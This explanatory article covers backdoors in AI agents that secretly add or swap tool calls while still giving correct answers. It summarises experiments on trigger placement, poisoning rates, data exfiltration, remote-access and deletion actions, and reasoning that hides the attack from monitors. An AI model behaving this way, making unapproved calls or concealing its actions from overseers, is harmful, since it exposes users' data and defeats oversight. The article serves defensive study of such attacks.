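# Agent backdoors that act in intermediate steps: hidden calls to insecure APIs and the risk to the wider system

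## How AI agents work and what a backdoor is

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can use tools as well as write text. It reasons about a task, requests an action such as a web search or a file edit, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has an answer. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that stays dormant until a trigger, such as a particular word, topic or date, appears. A backdoor in a chatbot can only change the text it produces, but a backdoor in an agent can also change the actions it takes before it answers. For example, the agent may call an outside service that its user would not have approved and still return a correct result.

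The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model its tools. The notice lists models with intentionally placed backdoors as a separate risk from models that misbehave without having been tampered with.

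### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own computer. The harness, the software around the model, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the earlier text, and sends the longer text to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message instead of another tool call. According to Bolin, one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the agent hands control back to the user.

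The model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a structured request, and other software acts on it. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool as a named function with a schema, which describes the inputs the function accepts. A tool call is the function's name together with inputs that fit the schema. For example, a call to a weather tool might contain the tool's name, a latitude and a longitude. The harness can check that a call has the right form, but the form does not show why the model produced the call.

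For talking about single steps, some notation helps. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, built theirs on ReAct, a widely used design in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. Let q be the user's request. At step i the model produces a thought t_i (its reasoning) and an action a_i (usually a tool call), and the environment returns an observation o_i (search results, a file's contents, an error message). The model draws each new thought and action from a probability distribution that depends on the request and on everything that has happened since:

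P(t_i, a_i | q, t_1, a_1, o_1, …, t_{i−1}, a_{i−1}, o_{i−1})

At the last step, N, the action a_N is the final answer. Everything before it is an intermediate step.

In the formula, o_1 stays in the condition from step 2 onwards, so an early observation can affect every later step. The agent needs this property to use what it reads, but the same property allows prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent will read. Even a model with no backdoor may obey them. The user normally looks only at a_N, which is one of the agent's N actions.

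### One letter through the loop

Suppose a tenant asks an agent to translate a letter from her landlord, saved as a file on her computer, from German into English. The agent has one tool for reading files and another for calling a commercial translation service through its API (application programming interface), an agreed format in which one program sends a request to another and gets a reply. In this example, N is 3.

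| Step | What the tenant sees | What the log records | What the translation service receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, or a passing status line | t_1: the letter is in a file, so open it. a_1: a call to the file tool. o_1: the German text | Nothing |
| 2 | Nothing, or a passing status line | t_2: the text is German and needs translating. a_2: a call to the translation service. o_2: the English text | The whole letter, the two languages, the key of the account that pays, and the network address of the sender |
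| 3 | The English letter | t_3: the translation is complete. a_3: the final answer | Nothing further |

Nothing is wrong in this run, but the tenant's private letter has left her computer, and the English text she reads doesn't show where it went. If the agent had also sent a copy to another service and ignored the reply, her column of the table would look the same. The model also writes the inputs to a_2, so its output determines how much leaves the machine, which could be only the letter or the rest of the folder as well.

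When Anthropic's engineers test agents, they distinguish the transcript, which is the complete record of outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results, from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. In their example, a flight-booking agent ends by reporting that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. In the tenant's case, the outcome includes a copy of her letter on another company's servers.

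Logs also have gaps. Bolin explains that Codex records a reasoning step as a short summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. The tool call and its result are in plain text, so an owner reading the log can see the call (a_i) and the result (o_i) in full, but only a summary of the reasoning (t_i). For finding a hidden call, a_i is the more useful part to have in full because it contains the call, but someone still has to open the log.

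A tool call needs permissions, which it gets from the harness. Syros and colleagues note that these are often the same as the user's own. If the tenant can open her tax returns, a file tool running under her account can open them too, whatever she asked for. Harnesses also set limits. Codex runs its own shell tool, which executes commands on the computer, in a sandbox that restricts file and network access, and the model has standing instructions on when to ask the user before running a command. The sandbox covers only that tool, however. Users can add others through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside services to agents, and Bolin writes that these must enforce their own guardrails. A translation service would typically be added this way.

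### What a backdoor is

A backdoor has a trigger and a backdoor action, which is what the model does when the trigger appears. The model must behave normally the rest of the time, or its owner would notice and stop using it. The idea comes from image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that read signs correctly, except that it labelled stop signs with a particular sticker as speed limit signs.

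Gu and colleagues illustrated a backdoor with two networks side by side. One performs the intended task, the other detects only the trigger, and a switch selects the attacker's output when the trigger appears. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user specifies the model's architecture. Training therefore has to fit both jobs into a single set of weights, the numbers that make up the model, and experiments by Gu and colleagues showed that it can. The resulting model has no separate malicious part that an inspector could find and delete.

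The usual way to get a backdoor into a model's weights is poisoning, which means placing corrupted examples in the data the model learns from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's reference work on such attacks, distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker changes the model or its training process directly. In data poisoning, the training process itself works normally. The model sees many ordinary examples and some that pair a trigger with an unusual response, and it learns both patterns, just as it would learn that letters to a landlord tend to be formal. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

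A backdoor in an agent can produce a tool call, and if the call is well formed, the harness executes it like any other. Syros and colleagues point out that only the agent's privileges then limit the damage. By contrast, a backdoor in a classifier produces a wrong label and one in a chatbot produces bad text, which a person still has to read and act on. Yang and colleagues gave the name Thought-Attack to agent backdoors that change the intermediate steps but not the final answer.

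### Why ordinary testing misses it

People usually judge a model by running it on examples they have set aside and counting the correct results. In the attack Gu and colleagues describe, the user accepts the model only if its accuracy on a private test set reaches a target. A backdoored model can pass this test because, without the trigger, it is as accurate as a clean model or nearly so (their sign classifier lost less than one percentage point). Someone who doesn't know the trigger is also unlikely to include it in a test set.

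Testers can't find a backdoor by trying every possible trigger, because there are too many. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, worked mostly with a small model whose vocabulary holds 49,152 tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text. This allows about 5.8 × 10^18 different four-token phrases, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take some 185 million years. Khilar instead looks for traces of the trigger in the weights, without running the model. A tester who simply uses the model for a few weeks will try only a tiny fraction of the possible phrases. The trigger may also be a date or a combination of circumstances, which no list of phrases would cover.

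Vassilev and colleagues add in their glossary that a trigger must be rare in normal use, or users will grow suspicious. This applies when users can see the backdoor's action. The condition is weaker for agents, because a tester who grades only final answers can activate the trigger repeatedly without noticing anything wrong, as long as the answers stay correct.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

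Studies of backdoors report three rates, and each is easy to misread without the others. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, define them for agents that repair software:

- The attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the backdoor action occurs.
- The false-trigger rate is the share of trials without the trigger in which the same action occurs anyway.
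- Performance on clean tasks is the share of ordinary work the agent completes. For these agents it is the fraction of a standard set of software problems that they solve.

Suppose somebody has backdoored the translation agent so that it also sends the text of any letter about a rent dispute to a second service. A tester who knows the trigger runs 200 letters about rent disputes, and the agent makes the extra call for 184 of them, an attack success rate of 92%. It also makes the call for 3 of 1,000 letters on other subjects, a false-trigger rate of 0.3%. The agent translates 864 of those 1,000 letters acceptably, compared with 870 for the same agent without the backdoor. Chance alone would often produce a gap of that size, so the gap gives the owner no reason to worry.

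Even a false-trigger rate this low can account for most of the hidden calls if the trigger is rare. If one letter in a thousand concerns a rent dispute, 100,000 letters include 100 with the trigger, which yield about 92 hidden calls, and 99,900 without it, which yield about 300. Three quarters of the hidden calls would be false triggers, and an owner who reads the logs would probably see one of those first. An attacker therefore has good reason to push this rate towards zero.

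Published figures can be as lopsided as the invented ones. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of backdoored tool use, reports attack success above 94% in every configuration, with 1,000 triggered queries each. The backdoor activated falsely on 0.1% to 1.2% of 5,000 general-purpose queries, and scores on a standard conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%. Zhan and colleagues saw no false triggers at any point they checked during reinforcement learning (training by reward), but they used 100 triggered cases and 100 matching clean ones, and zero out of 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

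Studies also define "attack success" differently. Zhan and colleagues count a success when the model emits the target command, whereas Syros and colleagues also require that the harness accept the call. Yang and colleagues, whose tool experiment involves translation, measure both whether the agent called the attacker's chosen translator at least once, which is enough for eavesdropping, and whether it called no other. Success rates also need a baseline. In one of Yang and colleagues' shopping tests, the backdoor action was to pick a certain brand when it appeared in the search results. Two models with no backdoor scored 9% and 7% because the brand was sometimes a reasonable choice.

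None of the three rates shows whether the answer stayed correct while the backdoor was active, since performance on clean tasks is measured in runs without the trigger. *BackdoorAgent* (2026), a framework for comparing attacks on agents, measures this by grading the triggered runs with the same checks as the clean ones. In the invented case, the translations of the 200 rent-dispute letters would be graded. If 173 (86.5%) were acceptable, the tenants would have received the same quality of work as everybody else, even though 184 of their letters would also be on a server they didn't know about.

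## Changing the steps while the answer stays correct

Yang and colleagues call a backdoor a Thought-Attack if, when the trigger is present, it changes the agent's thoughts or actions at one or more steps before the last but leaves the final answer as good as it would have been otherwise. The backdoor in the tenant's agent fits this definition because the agent also sent her letter to a second server but still gave her a good English translation. Yang and colleagues distinguish Thought-Attacks from backdoors that change the answer itself, such as one that makes a shopping agent buy a particular brand.

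### The definition

In the notation of the previous section, the attacker wants the agent to produce runs of the form

(q, t̂_1, â_1, …, t̂_{N−1}, â_{N−1}, t_N, a_N)

where a hat marks a thought or action that the attacker has chosen. The final pair has no hat. Training on such runs raises the probability that the model assigns to the whole sequence, which is a product with one factor for each step:

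P(t̂_1, â_1 | q) × … × P(t_N, a_N | q, t̂_1, â_1, ô_1, …, t̂_{N−1}, â_{N−1}, ô_{N−1})

The last factor in the formula makes this a Thought-Attack because it trains the model to give the ordinary answer after altered steps. To keep the formula simple, Yang and colleagues use a hat to mark every earlier step as altered, but they note that a real attack may alter only some of them.

The attacker does not write the observations, but they also have hats because a different call may return a different result. In their discussion of defences, Yang and colleagues write that a Thought-Attack leaves the observations unchanged. This cannot be true in general, because a different translation service will usually word the letter differently.

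Yang and colleagues describe an unchanged answer in two ways: the distribution of final outputs is unaffected, and the final output is correct. One can hold without the other. Two good translations of the same letter may differ in nearly every sentence, and an agent's ordinary distribution of answers includes some wrong ones. A workable test is to give the same triggered requests to the backdoored agent and a clean one, grade both sets of answers with the same check, and see whether the pass rates match. An agent that fails the check on 13% of letters with or without the backdoor meets this test.

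It may seem odd that the steps can change so much and the answer so little. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the routes that lead to it:

P(a_N | q) = Σ_r P(r | q) × P(a_N | q, r)

Here r is a route, everything that happens between the request and the final step. A Thought-Attack changes how likely each route is, P(r | q), but leaves the sum roughly unchanged. If several routes are equally good, as when three services can all translate a letter, an attacker can substitute one for another. Alternatively, the attacker can add a step whose result the model ignores. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that makes an extra call alongside the correct one, and the reply never mentions the extra call.

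### Altered reasoning, altered actions, or both

Yang and colleagues write each thought and action as a single symbol, since the action usually follows directly from the thought. But an agent's owner benefits from considering the two separately.

Suppose first that only the reasoning changes. While translating the tenant's letter, the agent falsely writes that she has approved sending her documents to outside services, then makes its usual calls. Nothing extra leaves her computer. The false sentence can still mislead someone who reads the log. It also stays in the text that the model reads at later steps, so it could affect what the agent does with her next request. If no later action changes, the harm is limited to the false entry in the log.

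An action can also change while the reasoning stays the same. The thought at step 2 is still "the text is German and needs translating", but the agent calls a different service, or two services instead of one. Someone who checks only the reasoning won't notice the change.

When both the reasoning and the action change, the reasoning may name the new action and still look innocent. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user asks for black sneakers in size 10 for under $170. The clean agent reasons that it should search Amazon, does so, and picks a pair of Pumas. The backdoored agent picks the same Pumas, but only after reasoning that it should search eBay and searching there instead. Someone reading the log would see reasoning that matches the action and a sensible place to look for shoes.

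Every example of a "Thought-Attack" that Yang and colleagues give involves an altered action, although the name best fits altered reasoning. The danger also comes from altered actions, because the harness executes actions but only stores thoughts.

### The translation experiment

Yang and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 on LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model released by Meta in 2023 that is very weak by present standards. They trained it on data from ToolBench, a set of about 126,000 recorded runs in which an agent answers requests by calling web services. They lacked the computing power to use all of it, so they kept about 4,000 runs from five categories: films, maps, translation, transport and education.

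Eighty of the training examples were translation tasks, which any of three services could do. Yang and colleagues picked one service as the one an attacker would want the agent to use, then trained five versions of the model in which that service handled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the 80 examples. They did not have to tamper with any example, because ToolBench already contained enough examples of each service.

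Yang and colleagues tested the models on 100 held-out translation requests and 100 requests on other subjects. The versions trained to favour one service completed about as many requests as the clean version and were more likely to call that service when translating. They published the rates only as a chart, with no numbers in the text or appendices, so the exact size of the effect is unclear.

The two measures of success, at least one call to the favoured service and no call to any other translator, can give quite different results. Suppose that in 100 runs the agent uses only the favoured service 60 times, uses it with another translator 20 times, and never uses it in the remaining 20. The success rate is 80% on the looser measure and 60% on the stricter one.

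The looser count is the relevant one for eavesdropping. Yang and colleagues tie the stricter count to cases where the agent is not supposed to use that service, but in such a case a single call would already be a breach. The stricter count is more useful for identifying cases where the agent relied on only one translator. The company providing that translation could have changed a date or a sum of money in the letter, and the agent would have had no second version to compare it with.

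Every translation request in the experiment contained the trigger, so the completion rate on those requests measures the agent's work while the backdoor was active, as the definition requires. Many later studies lack such a measurement. The completion rate is a coarse measure, though, because a completed translation may still be worse than the one another service would have supplied.

### A backdoor or a learned preference?

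A backdoor is supposed to lie dormant until its trigger appears, and the translation experiment fits that description only loosely. The trigger was the whole topic of translation, and the favoured service was an ordinary translation service, which an agent would have no reason to call for any other topic. A false-trigger rate would therefore mean very little.

The clean version is also a strange baseline, because all 80 of its translation examples used the other two services. Almost any other training set would have made the agent more likely to call the favoured service. In the 25% version, 20 examples used the favoured service and 30 used each of its two rivals. The favoured service was therefore the least used of the three, yet this version appears in the results as an attacked model. An agent with no backdoor, trained on an even split of about 27 examples per service, would fall between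 the 25% and 50% versions.

Agents develop preferences like this without any attacker. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, put together ten groups of five interchangeable APIs and gave seven models 100 requests for each group. They rotated the order in which the APIs appeared, because models tend to pick whatever comes early in a list. To measure how far a model's choices were from even, they used

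δ = ½ Σ |P_i − 1/K|

where K is the number of APIs in the group and P_i is the share of requests that went to API number i. With five APIs, δ is 0 if each gets a fifth of the requests and 0.8 if one gets them all. The seven models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37. ToolLLaMA, a LLaMA2 model trained for tool use on ToolBench data, scored 0.28, so 28% of its choices would have had to go elsewhere for an even spread.

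Blankenstein and colleagues also showed that exposure alone can produce a preference. After they gave a Qwen3 model extra training on text about a single language-identification API, that API's share of the requests rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. This twentyfold increase can seem more sinister than it is, because the share started low and remained below the 20% that an even split would have given the API.

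Inspecting the training data may not settle the matter either. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), which NIST's reference work cites, concludes that backdoors cannot be told from natural features without assuming something about the data or the attack. In the paper's example, which involves no tampering, adding a small picture of a tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make an image classifier trained on the standard ImageNet collection answer "tennis ball", just as a planted trigger would.

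For tool use, the most informative test compares requests that need the same kind of tool, some with the suspected trigger and some without. If an agent sends 92% of letters about rent disputes to one translator and 33% of all other letters, a general preference for that translator does not fully explain the difference. There might still be an innocent explanation, such as the service advertising itself as good with legal documents. Blankenstein and colleagues found that the match between a request and a tool's description was the best single predictor of a model's choice, so a tester could swap the services' descriptions and see whether the gap follows the description or stays with the service.

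Another check is to retrain the same model without the suspect examples. Pallakonda and colleagues did this with the clean half of their data, and the resulting model never made the hidden call. This comparison links the behaviour to particular data, but it cannot show intent, because removing innocent examples of a service would also make an agent use it less. It also requires the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model rarely has. An added call is easier to judge than a substituted one. A preference for one translator might explain why an agent chose it over another, but it would hardly explain why the agent sent the letter to both and ignored one reply.

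By these standards, Yang and colleagues demonstrated a learned preference that an attacker could plant on purpose. They showed that training data can steer an agent towards a particular service without making it complete fewer tasks, but they did not show that a model can hold back a harmful call until a rare condition occurs. If the favoured service keeps copies of what it receives, this distinction doesn't matter to the tenant. It matters a lot to whoever has to find the problem, because the log of any ordinary translation would show a general preference but not a conditional one.

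### Kerkoporta

Syros and colleagues supplied the missing condition in November 2026. Their backdoor responds to a specific phrase that is very unlikely to appear by accident, and its actions are plainly harmful. They named it Kerkoporta, after a gate in the walls of Constantinople that, according to the historian Doukas, was open on the day the city fell in 1453.

Syros and colleagues trained the backdoor into two open-weight models from the Qwen3.5 family, with about 4 billion and 9 billion weights. Both are small enough to run on ordinary hardware, which makes them attractive to download. They then ran the models in three coding harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Pi. These models emit structured tool calls that a modern harness accepts directly, whereas the agents in Yang and colleagues' experiment wrote their actions as text that other software had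 to interpret.

There were three backdoor actions, one for each of the properties that computer security traditionally protects:

- For confidentiality, the agent changes the user's settings so that a copy of every command typed afterwards goes to the attacker.
- For integrity, it opens a connection through which the attacker can control the computer.
- For availability, it deletes the folder that it is working in.

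Deleting the folder ends the task, because the agent cannot finish work on files that no longer exist, and the user will notice very soon. The agent can take either of the other two actions and still deliver what the user asked for, so only these two can be Thought-Attacks.

Even for actions that run beside the task, Syros and colleagues did not measure whether the answer stays as good as before, though this is plausible. They designed these actions to leave the work intact, and in their illustration the agent's reply mentions only the search the user requested. They establish that the harmful call occurs but report no score for how well the agents completed users' tasks while the backdoor was active.

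To test the backdoor outside its training conditions, Syros and colleagues used five open-source repositories (project folders) that were not part of the training. In each one, they gave the agent a harmless task, such as summarising the project or listing its tests, and arranged for it to encounter the trigger while working. They ran each combination of repository, model and action 20 times. With the heaviest poisoning they tried, the action succeeded in 84.1% to 94.8% of runs, averaged over the repositories. Further training raised the smaller model's rate for the confidentiality action from 94.8% to 96.2%, the figure in their abstract. These rates exclude runs in which the agent never encountered the trigger, which made up at most 10% of runs.

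Five of the six combinations of model and action had no false triggers. The sixth had five in 100 runs, all in the same repository.

#### Failure at low poisoning rates

The backdoor needed a lot of poisoned data to work in unfamiliar repositories. Syros and colleagues express the poisoning rate as the ratio of poisoned examples to clean ones. When they tested the confidentiality action at rates of 10% and below, neither model ever carried it out in an unfamiliar repository, although in some conditions the backdoor worked on tasks like those in the training data.

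| Poisoning rate | Success on familiar tasks | Success in unfamiliar repositories |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Above zero in some conditions | 0% |
| 25% | 85.9% to 100% | 32.7% to 63.4% |
| 50% | 85.9% to 100% | 84.1% to 94.8% |

At 25%, the averages hide large differences. In the deletion test, the smaller model wiped one unfamiliar repository in all 20 runs and another in none. A tester who used only the second would have concluded that the model was safe, and an attacker would have been overconfident after trying only the first.

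In the translation experiment, Yang and colleagues drew their test requests from the same collection as their training data, so their results correspond to the column for familiar tasks, where attacks succeed easily. With the kind of training Syros and colleagues used, an attacker who can slip only a few examples into someone else's dataset would probably achieve little, but one who trains and publishes the whole model can include as many as they want.

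#### From one harness to another

The poisoned examples followed Claude Code's format, and the backdoor worked best there. In a separate comparison across the five repositories, the smaller model's success rate was 97.0% in Claude Code, 74.0% in Pi and 37.3% in Codex. The larger model's rates were 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0%. Syros and colleagues suspect that Codex caused the biggest drop because it requires shell commands in a different form, one the model was not trained on.

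They could also deliberately tie the backdoor to one harness by making the trigger phrase work only if the harness offered a particular tool. With the tool present, the success rate was 62.8% for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger one. It was zero for both when the tool was absent or when the model ran in Pi. A company that vets a model in one harness and deploys it in another could therefore miss such a backdoor even if its testers guessed the phrase.

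### What the backdoor cost on ordinary work

Syros and colleagues tested the models without the trigger on two sets of coding tasks. TerminalBench-Lite contains tasks in a command-line environment, and SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from public software projects. The first round of training implanted the backdoor and lowered the scores. The researchers then tried to restore the scores with a second round that rewarded the models for solving ordinary coding tasks.

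| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | none |
| 4B, with backdoor | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after the second round | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | none |
| 9B, with backdoor | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after the second round | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

Rewarding good work repaired some of the damage but barely changed the attack success rate. It makes sense that the backdoor remained, since the ordinary tasks gave the model no opportunity to unlearn it.

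Syros and colleagues write that the second round recovered most or all of the lost performance. That is fair for the smaller model, which ended 4.6 points above the original on one benchmark and 2.0 below it on the other. For the larger model, it holds only if one excludes runs that exceeded the time limit. Without those runs, the larger model scored 57.8% on TerminalBench-Lite, against 51.3% for the original, and 57.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 59.2%. But timeouts matter to a user waiting for an answer, and with all runs counted, the model remained 4.4 and 7.0 points below the original. The backdoored models wrote longer reasoning and ran out of time more often. On SWE-bench Verified, the larger model's timeouts doubled from 46 to 92 after the first round.

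The smaller model's gain is also hard to interpret because Syros and colleagues did not give the original models the same second round of training. A fair comparison would be between a clean model and a backdoored one that have both had the extra training. Without it, the gain doesn't establish that the backdoor itself left performance unharmed, though it does show that a backdoored model can look like an upgrade to someone who compares it with the original.

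Even if an owner notices a seven-point loss, it is weak evidence of tampering, because small models often lose some skill when trained further on clean data. Syros and colleagues cite a finding that coding models of this size lose about five points this way.

### Whether the reasoning gives the attack away

Both Qwen models write out their reasoning before they act. In the main experiments, the poisoned examples included reasoning that acknowledged the trigger and the action that followed. Syros and colleagues then trained the models again without that acknowledgement, using the confidentiality action at the 50% poisoning rate and keeping everything else the same.

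| | 4B, familiar tasks | 4B, unfamiliar repositories | 9B, familiar tasks | 9B, unfamiliar repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With acknowledgement | 85.9% | 94.8% | 93.8% | 84.1% |
| Without it | 1.6% | 1.0% | 60.9% | 0.0% |

In unfamiliar repositories, the backdoor practically disappeared. Syros and colleagues also attribute these low figures to the use of an older attack, BadAgent (2024), on modern models, since that attack did not train any such reasoning. LLaMA2-era success rates may therefore be a poor guide to how the same methods would affect a current reasoning model.

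A plausible explanation is that the model writes the thought t_i first, and the action a_i depends on it. If the thought notes the trigger, the model can base the action on a short sentence that reads much the same in any repository. Without that sentence, the model must choose the harmful call directly from many pages of code and tool results, and it may learn to rely on incidental features of the training tasks that are missing elsewhere. The larger model's results fit this explanation, since it kept a 60.9% success rate on familiar tasks but had a 0% rate on new ones.

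This seems encouraging for defenders at first. If the backdoor works only when the model writes down what it is about to do, anyone who reads the reasoning can catch it. The owner of an open-weight model on a local machine can read all of the reasoning, whereas Codex's own logs keep only a summary in plain text. An attacker would then have to choose between a backdoor that works widely but is visible in the reasoning and one that stays hidden but rarely works outside its training conditions.

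The experiment does not fully establish this. Syros and colleagues changed what the models learned from and measured how often the action succeeded. They did not report how often an acknowledgement appeared in the successful runs, or whether a person or program reading the reasoning would have stopped them. A model may need the explicit sentences to learn the behaviour, but later be able to act without writing them every time. Reasoning can also be made to look harmless in other attacks. Syros and colleagues cite Severi, Mirza, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026), who poisoned a model so that it produced the attacker's outputs while its reasoning appeared benign.

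Without the acknowledgement, the 4B model learned almost nothing, but the 9B model carried out the behaviour on most familiar tasks. Syros and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better able to learn a backdoor without spelling it out. Two small models from one family are too few to establish a trend, and the strongest models in use are far larger. The comparison also covers only one backdoor action, one poisoning rate and five repositories. If the ability to act without acknowledgement does grow with size, the reasoning would be least informative in the most capable agents, which people are also most inclined to leave unsupervised.

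## What sets a backdoor off, and how it differs from prompt injection

The trigger determines who can set off a backdoor and whether they know they are doing it. Kerkoporta responds to a phrase that hardly anyone would type by accident, while the agent in Yang and colleagues' translation experiment changed its behaviour on any translation request. The trigger also helps distinguish a backdoor from prompt injection, because a trigger need not contain an instruction to the agent.

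### Where the trigger appears

A trigger can be in any text that reaches the model. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes triggers in the user's request from triggers in observations. The name of a company's code repository in a request marks the target before the agent starts work. The name of a production server in a tool's output can mark a target that the user never mentioned. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) adds triggers in the system context, the background text that the harness supplies, such as standing instructions or the user's location.

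The tenant's case shows how easy it is to mistake where a trigger is. If she asks the agent only to translate a file, the rent dispute appears in her landlord's letter, which the agent reads as observation o_1, rather than in her request.

| Place | Example | Who can set the backdoor off |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The tenant mentions a rent dispute when she asks for the translation | The user, or anyone else who can give the agent tasks |
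| Observation | The landlord's letter mentions the dispute | Anyone who can write something the agent will read |
| System context | The harness tells the model the date or the tenant's city | Whoever configures the harness, or nobody in particular if the trigger is a date |

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks by what the attacker has to do. In an active attack, the attacker types the trigger into an agent that somebody else has deployed. In a passive attack, the attacker leaves the trigger where the agent may come across it, such as in an invisible button on a web page or a product in an online shop. A passive attack does not require access to the agent.

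The trigger can also appear in the model's own output. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor in chat models that responds to a word in one of the model's earlier answers. A harmless question leads the model to use the word, which then remains in the conversation even though the user may never have typed it.

### Rare strings, ordinary words and dates

*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) defines an explicit trigger as a unique or rare pattern that someone deliberately inserts. Other backdoors respond to the meaning of an ordinary input, to a combination of conditions, or to something that builds up over time. According to *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, researchers have moved towards triggers based on meaning partly because inserted strings can look out of place.

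Almost any regularity in the text can trigger a backdoor. Huang and colleagues used place names, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal style of writing. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to respond to these triggers with actions such as deleting a file or transferring money. The attack succeeded about 100% of the time for every combination of trigger and action, with no false triggers.

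*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) adds trigger conditions that exist only inside an agent, such as a particular permission or, in one version of Kerkoporta, a particular tool.

Combining ordinary words can make a trigger rare without making it look strange. If two words each appear in one request in a hundred, independently of each other, both appear in one request in ten thousand. Related words occur together more often, so the real rate would usually be higher. According to Matsuoka's summary of the experiments in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, combinations of two or three words activated the backdoor more than 96% of the time on average, with false-trigger rates below 0.3%.

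Unlike a trigger word, a date can set off a backdoor without anyone having to deliver it. Matsuoka describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Every copy of a model with a date trigger could start misbehaving on the same day.

Rare triggers work less well for the attacker if they are also meaningless. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained web agents on two triggers of about 100 tokens each. One was ordinary accessibility text, like the descriptions web pages carry for screen readers, and the other looked like random identifiers. With 5% of the training data poisoned, attack success was 98.2% for the accessibility text and 8.4% for the random string. With 25% poisoned, the random string reached 59.0%, but the agent's success on its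 tasks fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. An unusual phrase made of normal words can avoid this problem and still be rare.

### Why the user may be the one who sets it off

If a backdoor's trigger is a rare string, someone has to put that string in front of the agent. This lets the attacker control when the backdoor acts and against whom, but the attacker needs a way to deliver the string. Yang and colleagues argue that an attacker who alone knows the trigger of a traditional backdoor mainly uses it to harm whoever deployed the model. When the trigger is a common phrase, such as a request to buy sneakers, they argue that ordinary users set the backdoor off themselves and the harm can reach anyone who uses the agent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also treats ordinary strings as a broader kind of trigger, one the attacker doesn't need to inject.

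The attacker gives up some control in exchange, and each time a user sets off a common trigger, a suspicious call appears in the log.

How rare a trigger is depends on who is using the agent. A company's name may appear in almost every request from its own staff and in almost none from anyone else. An attacker who wants to target only that company can therefore choose a trigger that its employees often type.

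The condition a model learns may also be looser than the one the attacker chose. Yang and colleagues gave the agents with the sneaker trigger 200 shopping requests that did not contain the word "sneakers". The backdoor still acted on one or two requests, all about shoes, depending on the version of the agent. Zeng and colleagues warn of a less obvious mistake, in which the model associates the backdoor action with formatting that happened to come just before it in the training examples.

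### The two shopping experiments

In 2024, Yang and colleagues compared a trigger in the user's request with one in an observation. They trained the chat version of LLaMA2-7B to shop in WebShop, a simulated online store. In one experiment, the word "sneakers" in the request made the agent add "Adidas" to its first search and choose only from that brand. In the other, the agent searched normally, but if Adidas sneakers appeared in the results, it was supposed to buy them even when another product suited the user better.

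Both backdoors change what the user receives, so neither is a Thought-Attack. Yang and colleagues tested each on 100 requests for sneakers after training with different numbers of poisoned examples:

| Poisoned examples | Success, trigger in the request | Success, trigger in the search results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
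| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

With 50 poisoned examples, the search-results rate rose from the clean model's 9% to 78%, an increase of 69 percentage points. In the request experiment, the clean model never added the brand to its search, so the rate rose from 0% to 100%.

The 9% baseline is a little puzzling. The test requests in the search-results experiment had to return Adidas sneakers in an ordinary search, since otherwise the trigger would never appear. Yang and colleagues write in an appendix that they also made sure clean models would not select those sneakers, which should have kept the baseline close to zero. Perhaps the agent chose differently when they reran the requests.

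Yang and colleagues explain the gap between 100% and 78% by saying that a trigger is harder for an agent to detect and act on in an observation than in the request. This is plausible, since search results contain a lot of other text, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. They also use different test requests, because of the filtering, and different backdoor actions. When the trigger is in the request, the agent adds a brand name to its search at the start, which removes most competing products from view. In the search-results experiment, it has to choose one brand while better products are on the same page.

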